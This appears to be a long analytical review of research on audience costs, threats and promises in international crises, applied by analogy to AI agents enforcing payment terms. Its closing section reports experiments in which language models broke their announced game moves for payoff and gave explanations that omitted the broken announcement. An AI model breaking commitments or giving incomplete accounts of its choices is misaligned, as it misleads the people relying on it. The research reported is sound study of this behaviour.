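Trager and Vavreck measured presidents' approval after every way the crisis could end, including victory and defeat in war. Approval was highest when the other country gave in. But a president could sometimes be more popular after fighting a war without winning it than after backing down from the threat. This strongly supports the idea that an audience can lock a leader into a commitment, but it gives little reason to think that leaders should be locked in this way.

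The president's party also affected approval. Democratic presidents had higher approval than Republicans after lost wars, while Republicans had higher approval after peaceful outcomes, specifically among independent voters. These effects were sometimes larger than the effect of winning or losing the war, but party did not change the basic penalty for an empty threat.

The earlier comparison also fails to isolate the penalty for breaking one's word, because a president who makes an empty threat has still threatened to use force, and some people dislike that whether or not anything follows. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) separated the two effects by adding a president who makes the threat and carries it out. The difference in approval between this president and one who stays out is the belligerence cost, and the difference between this president and one who backs down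 is the inconsistency cost. Together they make up the ordinary audience cost, which was 1.36 points on a seven-point approval scale. Belligerence accounted for 0.56 points and inconsistency for 0.80, so about two-fifths of the apparent penalty for backing down was disapproval of the threat itself.

In early 2023, Bassan-Nygate and colleagues repeated this experiment in seven democracies, with about 2,000 people in each comparison in each country (*The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, 2024). The table gives the change in average approval, again on a seven-point scale.

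| Country | Carrying out a threat rather than staying out | Backing down rather than carrying out the threat | Backing down rather than staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
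| All seven | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |
| Original US study | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |

The last column is the audience cost as Tomz measured it. People in all seven countries imposed one, though on average it was only about half as large as in the original study. They also preferred a leader who carried out the threat to one who backed down. The belligerence cost replicated much less well. Germans and Israelis penalised a leader for threatening and using force, while Indians, Nigerians and Americans rewarded it. In Brazil and Japan the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The American result had reversed since the original study, and Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suspect that the war in Ukraine had made intervention more popular.

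For an agent that has already made a threat, the middle column of figures matters most, and it ranks the countries quite differently from the last. Judged by the ordinary audience cost, an Israeli leader has more to fear from backing down than a Nigerian one, 0.75 against 0.52. But once they have both made a threat, the Nigerian leader would lose 1.96 by backing down instead of carrying it out, and the Israeli leader only 0.20. (The leader who carries out the threat also sends troops, so some of this difference must reflect what people think about sending troops, and not only what they think about broken threats.)

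Much of the variation comes from how hawkish people are, meaning how readily they support the use of force. On a hawkishness scale from 1 to 5, the fitted results imply that people at the bottom would lower a leader's rating by 0.46 for threatening and using force, and by another 0.39 for backing down instead. People at the top would raise the rating by 0.90 if the leader used force, but lower it by 1.35 from there if the leader backed down. An empty threat would therefore lower the rating by 0.85 among the most dovish people and 0.45 among the most hawkish. Just over half of the drop among doves is a reaction to the threat, while the drop among hawks is entirely a reaction to backing down. An agent with a dovish principal would do better to make fewer threats than to carry out more of them.

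### Breaking a promise to stay out

If people dislike inconsistency in itself, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. *Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 2,226 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The study used Tomz's invasion story with six endings.

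| What the president said | What the president did | Reason given | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | None | 51% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | None | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | None | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |

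A president who threatened to send troops and then didn't scored 22 points lower than one who had said all along that the country would stay out. A president who promised to stay out and then sent troops scored 12 points lower than one who had threatened to send troops and did. Both kinds of inconsistency made people more than 30 points more likely to think other countries would doubt America's word in future. Breaking the threat also made them over 30 points more likely to call the president incompetent, compared with only 8 points for breaking the promise.

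The same figures suggest that the belligerence cost was small. Approval was about the same for a president who threatened and sent troops (53%) as for one who stayed out throughout (51%), so this sample seems to have had no objection to threats as such, and nearly all of the 22 points came from backing down.

The result for promises is less certain. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment from the summer of 2021. People again punished a president who broke the threat, but they were no less supportive of one who broke the promise to stay out than of one who behaved consistently. The replicators suggest that earlier work may have overstated the importance of consistency, or that it matters only at certain times or in some contexts. Levy and colleagues had already suggested that the effect for promises might be weak because people may hear "we will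 stay out" as "we will stay out for now". They also found that people were more inclined to assume that a president had learned something new when the president went in than when the president backed out.

These results don't show that people care more about threats than about promises. The promise in these stories was made at least as much to the president's own voters as to anyone abroad, and it didn't offer anyone a benefit. Nobody had turned down other help because of it, whereas the buyer in the supply promise turns away other suppliers. People might be much angrier if the broken promise left someone without help they had counted on.

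### Audiences that know what they want

People also have opinions about what a leader should do, whatever the leader said earlier. In *Promises or Policies* (2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, Chaudoin tried to weigh these opinions against the dislike of inconsistency. Americans in the study read that a president was deciding whether to restrict imports of European metal brackets that threatened jobs at an American manufacturer. Some also read an argument against the restrictions. Everyone then learned that the president had imposed them.

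Approval was 68.8% among people who read no opposing argument, 67.5% among those who read that the restrictions would lead to job losses in construction, and 58.0% among those who read that the restrictions broke free-trade agreements and that Europe would sue. The 10.8-point drop in the last group looks like an ordinary audience cost, but its size depended on what people thought about trade.

| View of free trade | Approval with no opposing argument | Approval if told of the broken agreement | Difference |
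|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| No view either way | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |
| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |

Chaudoin concludes that a broken commitment matters mainly to people who have no firm opinion on the policy. People who favour free trade already disliked the trade restrictions that broke the commitment, and people who oppose free trade liked the restrictions too much to mind.

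These figures are weak evidence for that, though it is plausible. The drop was 8.8 points larger among people with no view than among supporters of free trade, but the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 9 points on that difference, so it could easily be chance. A vague objection that the restrictions would do more harm than good also lowered approval among people with no view by 7.6 points, so perhaps half of the 14-point drop came from hearing any objection at all.

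A follow-up gives somewhat better support, because it didn't rely on people's existing opinions. Chaudoin randomly chose half the participants to answer leading questions about unemployment and cheap foreign labour before they read the story. News of the broken agreement then lowered their approval by only 2.4 points, compared with about 10 points for everyone else. In another follow-up, with around 500 people, Chaudoin gave different reasons for objecting to the breach. The prospect of European retaliation, a ruling that the restrictions were illegal, and the charge of going back on America's word each lowered approval by between 10 and 12 points.

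A principal usually has a firm opinion about money, so when its agent tolerates a late payment and brings in 6 instead of 3, the principal resembles a protectionist reading about import restrictions more than someone with no view on trade. If Chaudoin is right, the principal will not be very angry that the agent said one thing and did another.

Critics have also questioned whether these experiments measure concern for a country's reputation. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that people dislike inconsistent politicians in any area of policy, so they will disapprove of one in a survey whatever they think about foreign affairs. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) similarly questions the evidence that voters punish empty threats for tarnishing the nation's honour. An agent deciding whether to follow through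 has to consider the penalty whatever the motive behind it. But the motive matters if the agent can give a reason for backing down, since a good reason might satisfy someone who worries about competence but not someone who simply dislikes broken commitments.

### Backing down with a reason

In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, giving a reason for backing down raised approval of the president from 29% to 65%. People in this group read that the president had backed down after receiving new information that getting involved was not in America's interest, and that military experts agreed. Their approval was 14 points higher than approval for staying out all along and 12 points higher than approval for carrying out the threat. When the researchers later tested the new information and the experts' agreement separately, each raised approval, though the information raised it slightly more.

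Other studies found similar but weaker results. Levendusky and Horowitz, who devised this test in 2012, found 39% approval for a president who backed down because of new information and 33% for one who never got involved, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Is There a Trump Effect*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) examined whether audiences would punish Donald Trump for abandoning flippant threats, and also found that a justification reduces the punishment.

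Giving a reason also helped presidents who broke a promise to stay out, but it only restored their approval to roughly the level of a consistent president.

If a leader can always find a good reason to back down, audience costs no longer make threats credible. A president who would get 65% for backing down with an explanation and 53% for sending troops has no political incentive to send them, and an opponent who knows this has less to fear from the threat. But the surveys probably exaggerate how easily a leader can justify backing down, because respondents were told as a fact that the president had received new information. Real voters have to decide whether to believe that, usually while the president's opponents are calling it an excuse.

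### From approval ratings to a principal's judgement

Because the experiments assigned stories at random, they can show that backing down causes disapproval among people who have just read about it, but not how many people would notice in real life or still care by the next election. Trager and Vavreck cite research by Chiozza and Goemans which found that democratic leaders who won wars could not expect to stay in office longer than those who lost them. This finding has several possible explanations, including that leaders choose their wars carefully, but it is a reason not to equate a fall of 16 or 22 points in a survey with losing power.

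A principal is much more likely than these voters to notice a broken threat and act on it, because it can read everything its agent wrote to a customer and can replace the agent the same day. But it also gains from leniency in the case at hand, which gives it a reason to excuse backing down that survey participants did not have. All of these experiments concerned presidents and prime ministers, so applying them to software is partly guesswork. People might be less forgiving of a program that backs down, or might not see it as having made a commitment at all.

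The finding about reasons probably carries over best, but it creates a problem because a language model can easily write a plausible explanation for almost anything. Suppose the principal penalises the agent by 4 for tolerating a late payment without a good reason, and by 1 if it accepts the agent's explanation. Without an explanation, the agent does better to suspend the customer, as it would with a forfeit of 4. With an accepted explanation, it gets 5 from tolerance and only 3 from suspension. If the principal accepts a share *e* of explanations, the average penalty is 4 − 3*e*, which exceeds the 3 needed to make suspension the better choice only when *e* is below one third. If the principal accepts more than one explanation in three, the agent does better on average to tolerate late payment, so the penalty no longer commits it to the threat.

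The principal could instead accept only reasons it can check and that the agent couldn't have known when it made the threat, such as a bank failure that delayed the customer's payment. The agent would still suspend everyone else, so the threat would lose little of its force, and the seller would get 6 instead of 3 from each customer with a genuine excuse. This is also closer to what the survey participants approved of, since they had no reason to doubt the president's information was real.

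A principal's willingness to accept explanations is more worrying when the commitment is a promise. If the supplier's costs rise to 18, delivery would cost the principal 8, so the principal will readily believe its agent's reasons for not delivering. The buyer loses 5 however good those reasons are. None of these experiments measured the reactions of the people whom a broken commitment had let down.

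## Do opponents respond to public threats and past conduct?

Voters' disapproval can make a leader's threat more credible only if the opponent expects it and takes it into account. Survey experiments can't show whether opponents do this, so political scientists have also studied real crises. But the historical record is hard to interpret because leaders choose which threats to make.

### Why the punishments on record are mild

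If leaders avoid crises in which their audiences would punish them heavily for backing down, most of the punishments that researchers can observe will be light. In *Looking for Audience Costs*, Schultz (2001) used a formal model and computer simulations to show how this selection bias hides audience costs, the punishments leaders face for backing down.

Suppose half of all threats succeed. A successful threat is worth 10 to the leader who makes it, and a leader whose threat fails backs down and incurs an audience cost. Making a threat is then worthwhile only if the audience cost is below 10.

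| Leaders | Audience cost each would pay | Average for all three | Average for those who make threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrats | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Democratic leaders | 4, 12, 20 | 12 | 4 |

On average, the democratic leaders would face penalties three times as large as the autocrats would, but only one democratic leader makes a threat, while all three autocrats do. A researcher who averaged only the penalties that leaders actually received would get about 4 for both groups and wrongly conclude that democratic audiences are no harsher.

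The suspension threat gives a more extreme result. An agent that would lose more than 3 for tolerating a late payment suspends the customer instead. So its principal's records contain only penalties of 3 or less, even if most agents face much larger ones.

Schultz concluded that tests based on observed punishments are biased against finding audience costs or a difference between democracies and other states. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, accept that this problem exists but think the argument goes too far. Leaders gain credibility from possible punishment only if they run some risk of it, and some do make threats that they then fail to carry out. In the example, one democratic leader still makes threats, and half of them fail.

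### Do democracies' threats work better?

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by looking at how opponents respond to threats rather than what happens to leaders who back down. If Fearon was right that democratic leaders face stronger audiences, opponents should give way to them more often. Several early studies seemed to confirm this. *Still Looking for Audience Costs* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012) reviews findings that democratic leaders were less likely to back down and that democracies met less resistance when they started disputes.

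But democracies could have this advantage without any audience costs. They might be better at choosing opponents who will give in. They also have fewer disputes over territory, which are especially likely to lead to war. And because democratic politics is more open, opponents can more easily see whether a country is united behind its government. In a 2001 book, Schultz argued that a threat is more credible when the opposition party supports it. That requires voters and politicians to agree with the threat, but nobody has to punish a leader for failing to carry it out.

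Voters also have to find out that their leader has backed down. Potter and Baum analysed 35 years of military disputes and found that democracies' threats were more credible only where the media reached most people and the opposition was strong. If either was missing, a leader could abandon a threat with little fear of punishment.

The early results also relied on data that were poorly suited to the question. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that the datasets researchers most often used contained few successful threats by democracies. Many of the disputes in them involved no threat. A state that started a border clash could be counted as successful if the other side didn't respond, even when the first state had demanded nothing. They built a new dataset of military threats in which one state demanded something of another, and found that democracies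 did no better than other states.

The standard dataset of militarised disputes also contained many errors. It lists cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Gibler, Miller and Little spent five years checking it against the historical record for *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*. They recommended dropping 251 disputes, over 10% of the total, and making major changes to another 234. When they repeated three earlier studies with corrected data, the results changed substantially, and some conclusions were reversed. One of those studies was about whether the target of a dispute responds with military action of its own. Many tests of democratic credibility use the same measure, so errors in it could easily create or hide a democratic advantage.

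The researchers who maintain the dataset disagree about how much this matters. *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020) accepted about 76% of the recommended deletions and mergers but disputed some of the overturned findings. Miller, Gibler and Little (2021), in *The Importance of Correct Measurement*, replied that this response contained substantial errors of its own. Neither side has shown that democracies' threats fail more often than other states'. But democracies' advantage depends on how researchers code a few hundred disputes, so it only weakly supports Fearon's theory.

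### Looking for audience costs in real crises

Snyder and Borghard instead examined how leaders, voters and opponents behaved in individual crises. They surveyed crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, then concentrated on those where audience costs should be easiest to find, such as crises with a clear ultimatum. They found hardly any evidence of audience costs and give four reasons why.

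1. Leaders rarely commit themselves clearly. They warn of "grave consequences" without specifying them, so they can later argue that the opponent never crossed the line or that some minor measure fulfilled the threat.
2. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said.
3. Voters care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat.
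4. Authoritarian opponents don't seem to think about domestic punishment in the way the theory requires.

The third reason is that leaders can lose public esteem for giving in even when they made no threat. Suppose a leader who gives in to a foreign rival loses 7 points of esteem without having made a threat and 8 after making one. The leader has a strong incentive to stand firm, but the threat added only 1 point to it. A study that counted all 8 points as an audience cost would greatly exaggerate the threat's effect.

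The Suez crisis of 1956 is their clearest example of a democracy failing to carry through an ultimatum. Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal in July, and Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt on 29 October. Britain and France then gave Israel and Egypt 12 hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it. Otherwise, they threatened to intervene in whatever strength was necessary. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force at the northern end of the canal. But the United States threatened to cut off financial help that Britain badly needed, and within about a week of the ultimatum Britain and France had accepted a ceasefire and begun to withdraw.

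The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, had therefore made a very specific threat and failed to get what he demanded. Gallup polls from the time show what the British public thought.

| When | Opinion | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Britain should give Egypt an ultimatum and send troops if it refuses | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Britain is right to take military action | 37% | 44% |
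| December | Britain was right to take military action | 49% | 36% |
| December | Britain was right to accept the ceasefire | 53% | 34% |

Even before Eden issued the ultimatum, more people opposed it than supported it, and most were glad when the fighting stopped. In August, 59% approved of the government's handling of the crisis, and just after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with Eden's handling. Eden resigned in January because of his health, though some hawkish members of his party may have gently encouraged him to go. His party won a larger majority at the next election. The opposition Labour Party attacked him for using force, not for stopping, and the 15 members of his own party who abstained in a confidence vote had wanted a tougher policy from the beginning. In France, satisfaction with the prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March.

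This fits poorly with the survey experiments, in which even people who disliked the use of force rated a leader lower for making an empty threat than for staying out. Snyder and Borghard suspect that surveys draw more attention to the broken threat than real news coverage would. But Suez is an imperfect test, because Britain did attack Egypt, and American pressure gave Eden the kind of reason for stopping that survey participants tend to accept. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain thought the half-hearted operation had carried out the threat. The polls also can't show how popular Eden would have been if he had never issued the ultimatum.

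Nasser's reaction is more revealing, because a threat is supposed to work by changing the opponent's mind. He had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but he cancelled the plan after seeing film of a huge antiwar rally in London. He did pay attention to the British public, but he saw that it wanted Eden to back down, which made the threat less credible.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 looks more favourable to the theory. In September, John F. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned that it had done so, he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care, because doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. The advisers discussed how a weak response would hurt him politically at home. Snyder and Borghard accept that this concern was real but point out that the public was already hawkish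 about Cuba and had pushed Kennedy into the warning.

They find no sign that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles because he thought American voters had left Kennedy unable to back down. Khrushchev's foreign minister had told him beforehand that the missiles would cause a political explosion in the United States, and he sent them anyway. American military power and the danger of war seem enough to explain his retreat. In return, Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

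The demand behind a threat can matter more than how publicly a leader makes the threat. After Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in 1979, the United States warned Iran, partly in private, not to harm them or put them on trial. Iran seems to have taken these warnings seriously, but it ignored Jimmy Carter's public threat of military action if it didn't release the hostages. Similarly, a seller's threat to suspend late payers could fail even if a customer is certain the seller will do it, because a customer with no money can't pay on time.

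### Would audience costs leave a trace?

*Audience Costs* (2012), a study of great-power crises by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, also found little evidence of the mechanism. Gartzke and Lupu share some of these doubts about the theory but think case studies are a poor way to test it. A leader who uses a speech to create audience costs has good reason not to write this down, because the public might not cooperate if it learned of the plan. Some leaders may also sense, without putting it into words, that a public promise to act will make retreat harder. The lack of a document describing the strategy is therefore weak evidence that nobody used it.

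Gartzke and Lupu also object to the choice of cases. If audience costs played little part in the crises where researchers most expected them, this counts against the theory, but it doesn't show that leaders can't use them. Gartzke and Lupu would prefer researchers to test the theory's assumptions directly, especially the assumption that the public knows enough about a crisis to punish a leader.

Their reply is convincing about leaders' private intentions. It is less convincing about Suez, where polls measured the audience's reaction directly, so we don't need to know what Eden was thinking. It also doesn't explain the lack of evidence from opponents. An opponent must notice an audience cost to respond to it, and it has little reason to hide this from its own advisers. The best explanation for the missing evidence is probably selection bias again, since an opponent that finds a threat completely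 convincing may give way before there is a crisis for historians to study.

### Estimating costs that nobody pays

If leaders avoid the largest audience costs, researchers can't observe those costs directly, but they can try to infer them from leaders' decisions. Kurizaki and Whang did this in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015), using a statistical model that includes leaders' strategic reasoning. They found audience costs under various types of government. Those in democracies were larger, sometimes so large that a leader might prefer war to concessions. But their data came from the years between the world wars, and their model assumed that a country's audience costs depend on how democratic it is.

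Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, dropped that assumption and estimated a separate audience cost for each country. In their model, two countries are at peace, in a crisis or at war in any month. Each chooses to act peacefully, make a hostile move such as a threat, or attack, without knowing what the other will choose. The more hostile choice determines the next month's situation, so either country can start a war alone, but both must act peacefully for there to be peace.

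Let the numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for peace, crisis and war. If *s* is the current situation, *a* is a country's own choice and *b* is its opponent's, the country pays an audience cost when

b ≥ s > a.

In a crisis (s = 2), this means the country acts peacefully while its opponent either continues the confrontation or attacks. If both sides act peacefully at the same time, neither is penalized.

Each country also has private reasons for its choices that vary from month to month, so the model predicts probabilities. If an option is worth *v* to a country on average, the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(*v*). Suppose a country in a crisis is deciding only between stepping back and holding firm, and stepping back is worth 1 more. It then steps back 73% of the time. Now let its audience cost rise by 2. If the opponent holds firm half the time, the expected cost of stepping back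 rises by 1, which cancels the advantage, and the country steps back only 50% of the time. If the opponent always holds firm, the figure falls to 27%. (This leaves out the effect on later months, which the full model includes.)

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco fitted the model to monthly data on 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. They looked for the audience costs and strategies that made the observed pattern of disputes most likely, while requiring each country's strategy to make sense given its opponent's. The pairs were at peace about 95% of the time. The model allowed a country to benefit from backing down, but they estimated a cost for every country. Costs were higher in democracies on average, though the correlation with a standard measure of democracy was only 0.18. Democracies with long-standing rivals, such as South Korea, Israel and India, had fairly moderate costs, possibly because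 voters give their leaders more freedom when a war would be especially dangerous.

They then calculated what would happen if one country's audience cost rose slightly. Each pair counts as two cases in the table, one for each country whose cost could rise.

| Effect of a higher audience cost for one country | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| That country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
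| That country starts more disputes | 81% |
| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
| The two countries are at peace more of the time | 65% |

In most of these cases, a country starts more disputes when it would lose more by backing down, although several earlier studies had found that it starts fewer. The country becomes more aggressive because it knows that it will hold firm and that its opponent will probably give way. But its opponent becomes more cautious, and this usually has the larger effect. When both countries would lose more by backing down, peace becomes more common in 80% of pairs. For North and South Korea, an increase of about two units in this loss on each side raises the long-run probability of peace by about 8 percentage points.

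Higher audience costs can also make disputes last longer. If Lebanon's audience cost rises by one unit, the probability of peace with Israel falls by about 10 percentage points. Both countries start fewer disputes, but those that occur last longer because they are harder for Lebanon to end.

This is better evidence that backing down does harm than that public threats cause the harm. In the model, a country can incur an audience cost without announcing anything, if it backs down before its opponent does. The estimate could therefore include wounded pride or a fear of looking weak abroad. The results also don't show that real opponents notice each other's audience costs, because the model assumes that opponents know these costs and respond sensibly. If Khrushchev was as inattentive to American politics as Snyder and Borghard believe, raising Kennedy's audience cost would have had much less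 effect on him than on an opponent in the model.

### Do opponents remember who backed down?

Opponents who take little notice of a leader's audience might still look at what the leader did last time. When an American ship arrived off Haiti in October 1993, demonstrators on the dock shouted "Mogadishu!", a reference to Bill Clinton's recent decision to pull out of Somalia after a small number of American deaths. They expected the Americans to back down again, and the ship did turn back. But the following year, Haiti's leaders gave in when Clinton threatened to invade, even though only 31% of Americans supported the intervention.

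In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press argued that leaders facing a threat consider whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to do so, and pay little attention to its past behaviour. He examined how German leaders judged Britain and France before the Second World War, and how American and British officials judged the Soviet Union in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. If past conduct mattered much, Western officials should have taken him less seriously each time. Press found that they didn't, because Soviet military power was growing.

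Jonathan Mercer had reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), which examined crises before the First World War. He argued that people tend to blame unwelcome behaviour on character and explain welcome behaviour by circumstances. When a rival backs down, its opponent is pleased and assumes the rival had no choice on that occasion. When a rival stands firm, the opponent blames its stubborn character. So a state can get a reputation for resolve among its enemies, but seldom one for weakness. Its allies are disappointed when it backs down, so among them it can get a reputation for weakness but seldom one for resolve.

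If customers think like this, tolerating one late payment may do the seller little harm. A customer who keeps the service might assume that the seller made an exception because of a good payment record, rather than that it never suspends anyone. That would weaken the second view's case for suspending customers to protect a reputation. If Press is right, the case is weaker still, because customers will mostly consider the seller's payoffs, which are 6 for tolerating lateness and 3 for suspending.

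Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged both accounts in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They used statistics on many disputes instead of a few case studies, and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges than countries that had stood firm. They argued that case studies miss this because they begin once a crisis is under way, whereas a reputation for standing firm mainly prevents crises by discouraging challenges.

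The suspension threat shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 100 customers would like to pay late. They hear that the seller has suspended others, and 80 decide to pay on time. The other 20 have no money and pay late anyway. If a researcher asks those 20 why they paid late, they will talk about their finances, not the seller's record. The researcher might conclude that customers ignore past conduct, even though it changed the behaviour of 80 out of 100.

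Statistical studies have a different problem. Weak countries may back down more often and also attract more challenges, even if nobody remembers what they did before. Suppose 60 of 100 weak countries back down, and 20 of 100 strong ones do. Later, 30% of the weak countries and 10% of the strong ones face a new challenge, whether or not they backed down. That means 20 of the 80 countries that backed down are challenged (25%), compared with 20 of the 120 that stood firm (about 17%). Backing down appears to invite challenges, although in this example it has no effect. Researchers can adjust for military strength, but it is harder to adjust for things that opponents know about and datasets don't record.

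Even so, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo seem right about what crisis records can show. Press's evidence comes from great powers that had studied each other for years and were already in a confrontation. They knew a lot about each other's strength and interests, so they could learn little more from past conduct. In Kreps and Wilson's model, reputation matters because competitors are unsure what the chain store wants. A new customer usually knows much less about a seller's finances than American officials knew about the Soviet Union, so the customer has more reason to rely on the seller's record.

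### Threats that cost nothing

In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter tested whether threats can work without an audience. They ran a laboratory game, played for money, that was much like the chain-store example. A defender faced a series of possible entrants and could send them threats. These threats were only cheap talk, so in theory the entrants should ignore them.

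The threats nevertheless deterred entrants in the early rounds. Defenders also became more willing to fight after making a threat, even though no voters or principal would have punished them for backing down. So people may feel some pull to do what they said they would, and the people they threaten may expect this. Relying on the deterrent effect for long would be risky, since it appeared mainly in the early rounds, before entrants had seen much of how the defender behaved. The stakes of a laboratory game are also much lower than those of a military crisis, though perhaps not much lower than those of a late payment.

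The evidence on threats therefore supports the second view less strongly than its models do. Leaders probably do suffer for backing down, and a record of standing firm probably prevents some challenges. But there is little sign that opponents look closely at how a leader's own audience would react, and good evidence that they consider whether the leader has the means and motive to act. A seller that wants customers to pay on time would probably gain more from reducing what it loses when it suspends a customer, or from letting customers see that it has suspended others, than from announcing that its principal will be angry if it doesn't suspend them.

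Almost none of this evidence concerns promises. Snyder and Borghard chose to study only threats, and note that the literature on audience costs generally treats promises separately. The dispute datasets record hostile acts, so a state that quietly kept a burdensome promise would not appear in them. Some scholars have used audience costs to argue that democracies are more reliable allies, but tests of military threats can't settle whether they are. The target of a threat hopes the other side will back down, but a buyer who has turned away other suppliers needs the promise to be kept. The buyer therefore has much more reason to find out whether the supplier has broken its word before.

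## Do AI agents keep their word, and can they carry a reputation?

Before a buyer's agent turns away other suppliers, it needs to know how often the seller's agent does what it says it will do. Researchers have begun to measure this, mostly in simple games and simulated crises where failing to follow through has no consequences outside the test.

### Announcements in a single round

In April 2026, Shi and colleagues tested nine language models on six classic one-round games. They told each model in the prompt what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two versions of Qwen3. Across all the games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

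One of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, shows why a model might do this. Five diners agree to split the bill equally. A cheap dish costs 2 and gives enjoyment worth 5, while an expensive dish costs 8 and gives enjoyment worth 10.

| What the five order | Each cheap diner gets | Each expensive diner gets |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3 | |
| Four cheap, one expensive | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| One cheap, four expensive | −1.8 | 3.2 |
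| All expensive | | 2 |

A diner who switches to the expensive dish adds 6 to the bill but pays only 1.2 of it, and enjoys the meal 5 more. The diner therefore gains 3.8, whatever the others order, while each of the other four pays 1.2 more. If all five switch, they end up with 2 each instead of 3. Announcing a cheap dish is therefore much like making a promise, since the others want the diner to stick to it and the diner would gain by switching.

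With five diners, a model that had announced a cheap dish faced five scenarios, one for each possible number of others, from zero to four, who had announced the same. Six of the nine models ordered the expensive dish in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four, Qwen3-30B in two and Llama-3.3-70B in one.

The overall rate of 56.6% is harder to interpret, because a program that ignored its announcements could also score well above zero. In half of the Diner's Dilemma scenarios, the model had supposedly announced that it would order an expensive dish, and in the other half a cheap one. A program that always ordered the expensive dish would keep half of its announcements and break the other half, for a rate of 50%. GPT-5 scored exactly 50%. With three diners, DeepSeek-v3.2 also scored 50%, but by ordering the cheap dish every time.

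A program that ignored its own announcements would break half of them in the three games with two options and five-sixths in the three games with six options. Its average would be 66.7%, the same as GPT-5-mini's at every group size. The nine-model average is only about ten points lower, so announcing an action made little difference to what most of these models did. Qwen3-30B was the main exception, at 29.4%. But it also stuck to its announcements when changing course would have helped it and harmed nobody, so it may have been repeating what the prompt said.

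Many of the broken announcements did no harm. In a game called Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort level from 0 to 5 and gets three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own effort. If a player announced 5 and the lowest announcement among the others was 2, keeping to 5 would get that player 6 − 10 = −4. Dropping to 2 would get them 6 − 4 = 2, and nobody else would get any less. When the models could profit by breaking an announcement, they did so 73% of the time if the break was harmless like this one, and 38% of the time if it hurt the group. The games differ in other ways too, but this suggests that harm to others made the models less likely to break an announcement for gain.

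Shi and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.1, to read the models' explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. Most explanations either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging that the model was departing from it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing the best payoff without reflecting on their promises. But the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model could easily have considered its announcement and still left it out of a short explanation of why the expensive dish gave a better payoff.

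The design probably raised the rate of broken promises. The researchers assigned the announcements to the models, and a person might also feel less bound by a promise they hadn't chosen to make. The researchers also told each model to maximise its final payout, and nobody could punish it afterwards, so ordering the expensive dish was the correct answer. Instructions can make a large difference, as Sajja and Zimmermann found when they told newer models not to be the first to break a supply contract.

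### Ten rounds with the same partners

In a follow-up that July, Shi and colleagues let the agents write their own announcements. Groups of five played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. The agents then saw what everyone had announced and done, and gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5. They saw these scores again before the next round. The table shows how often agents went against their announcements when all five used the same model.

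| Game | What makes it difficult | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Everyone shares the cost of an expensive dish | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | The bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the group catches too many fish | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | One player must bear a cost or all suffer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
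| Public Goods | Players gain by keeping tokens that would help the group | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
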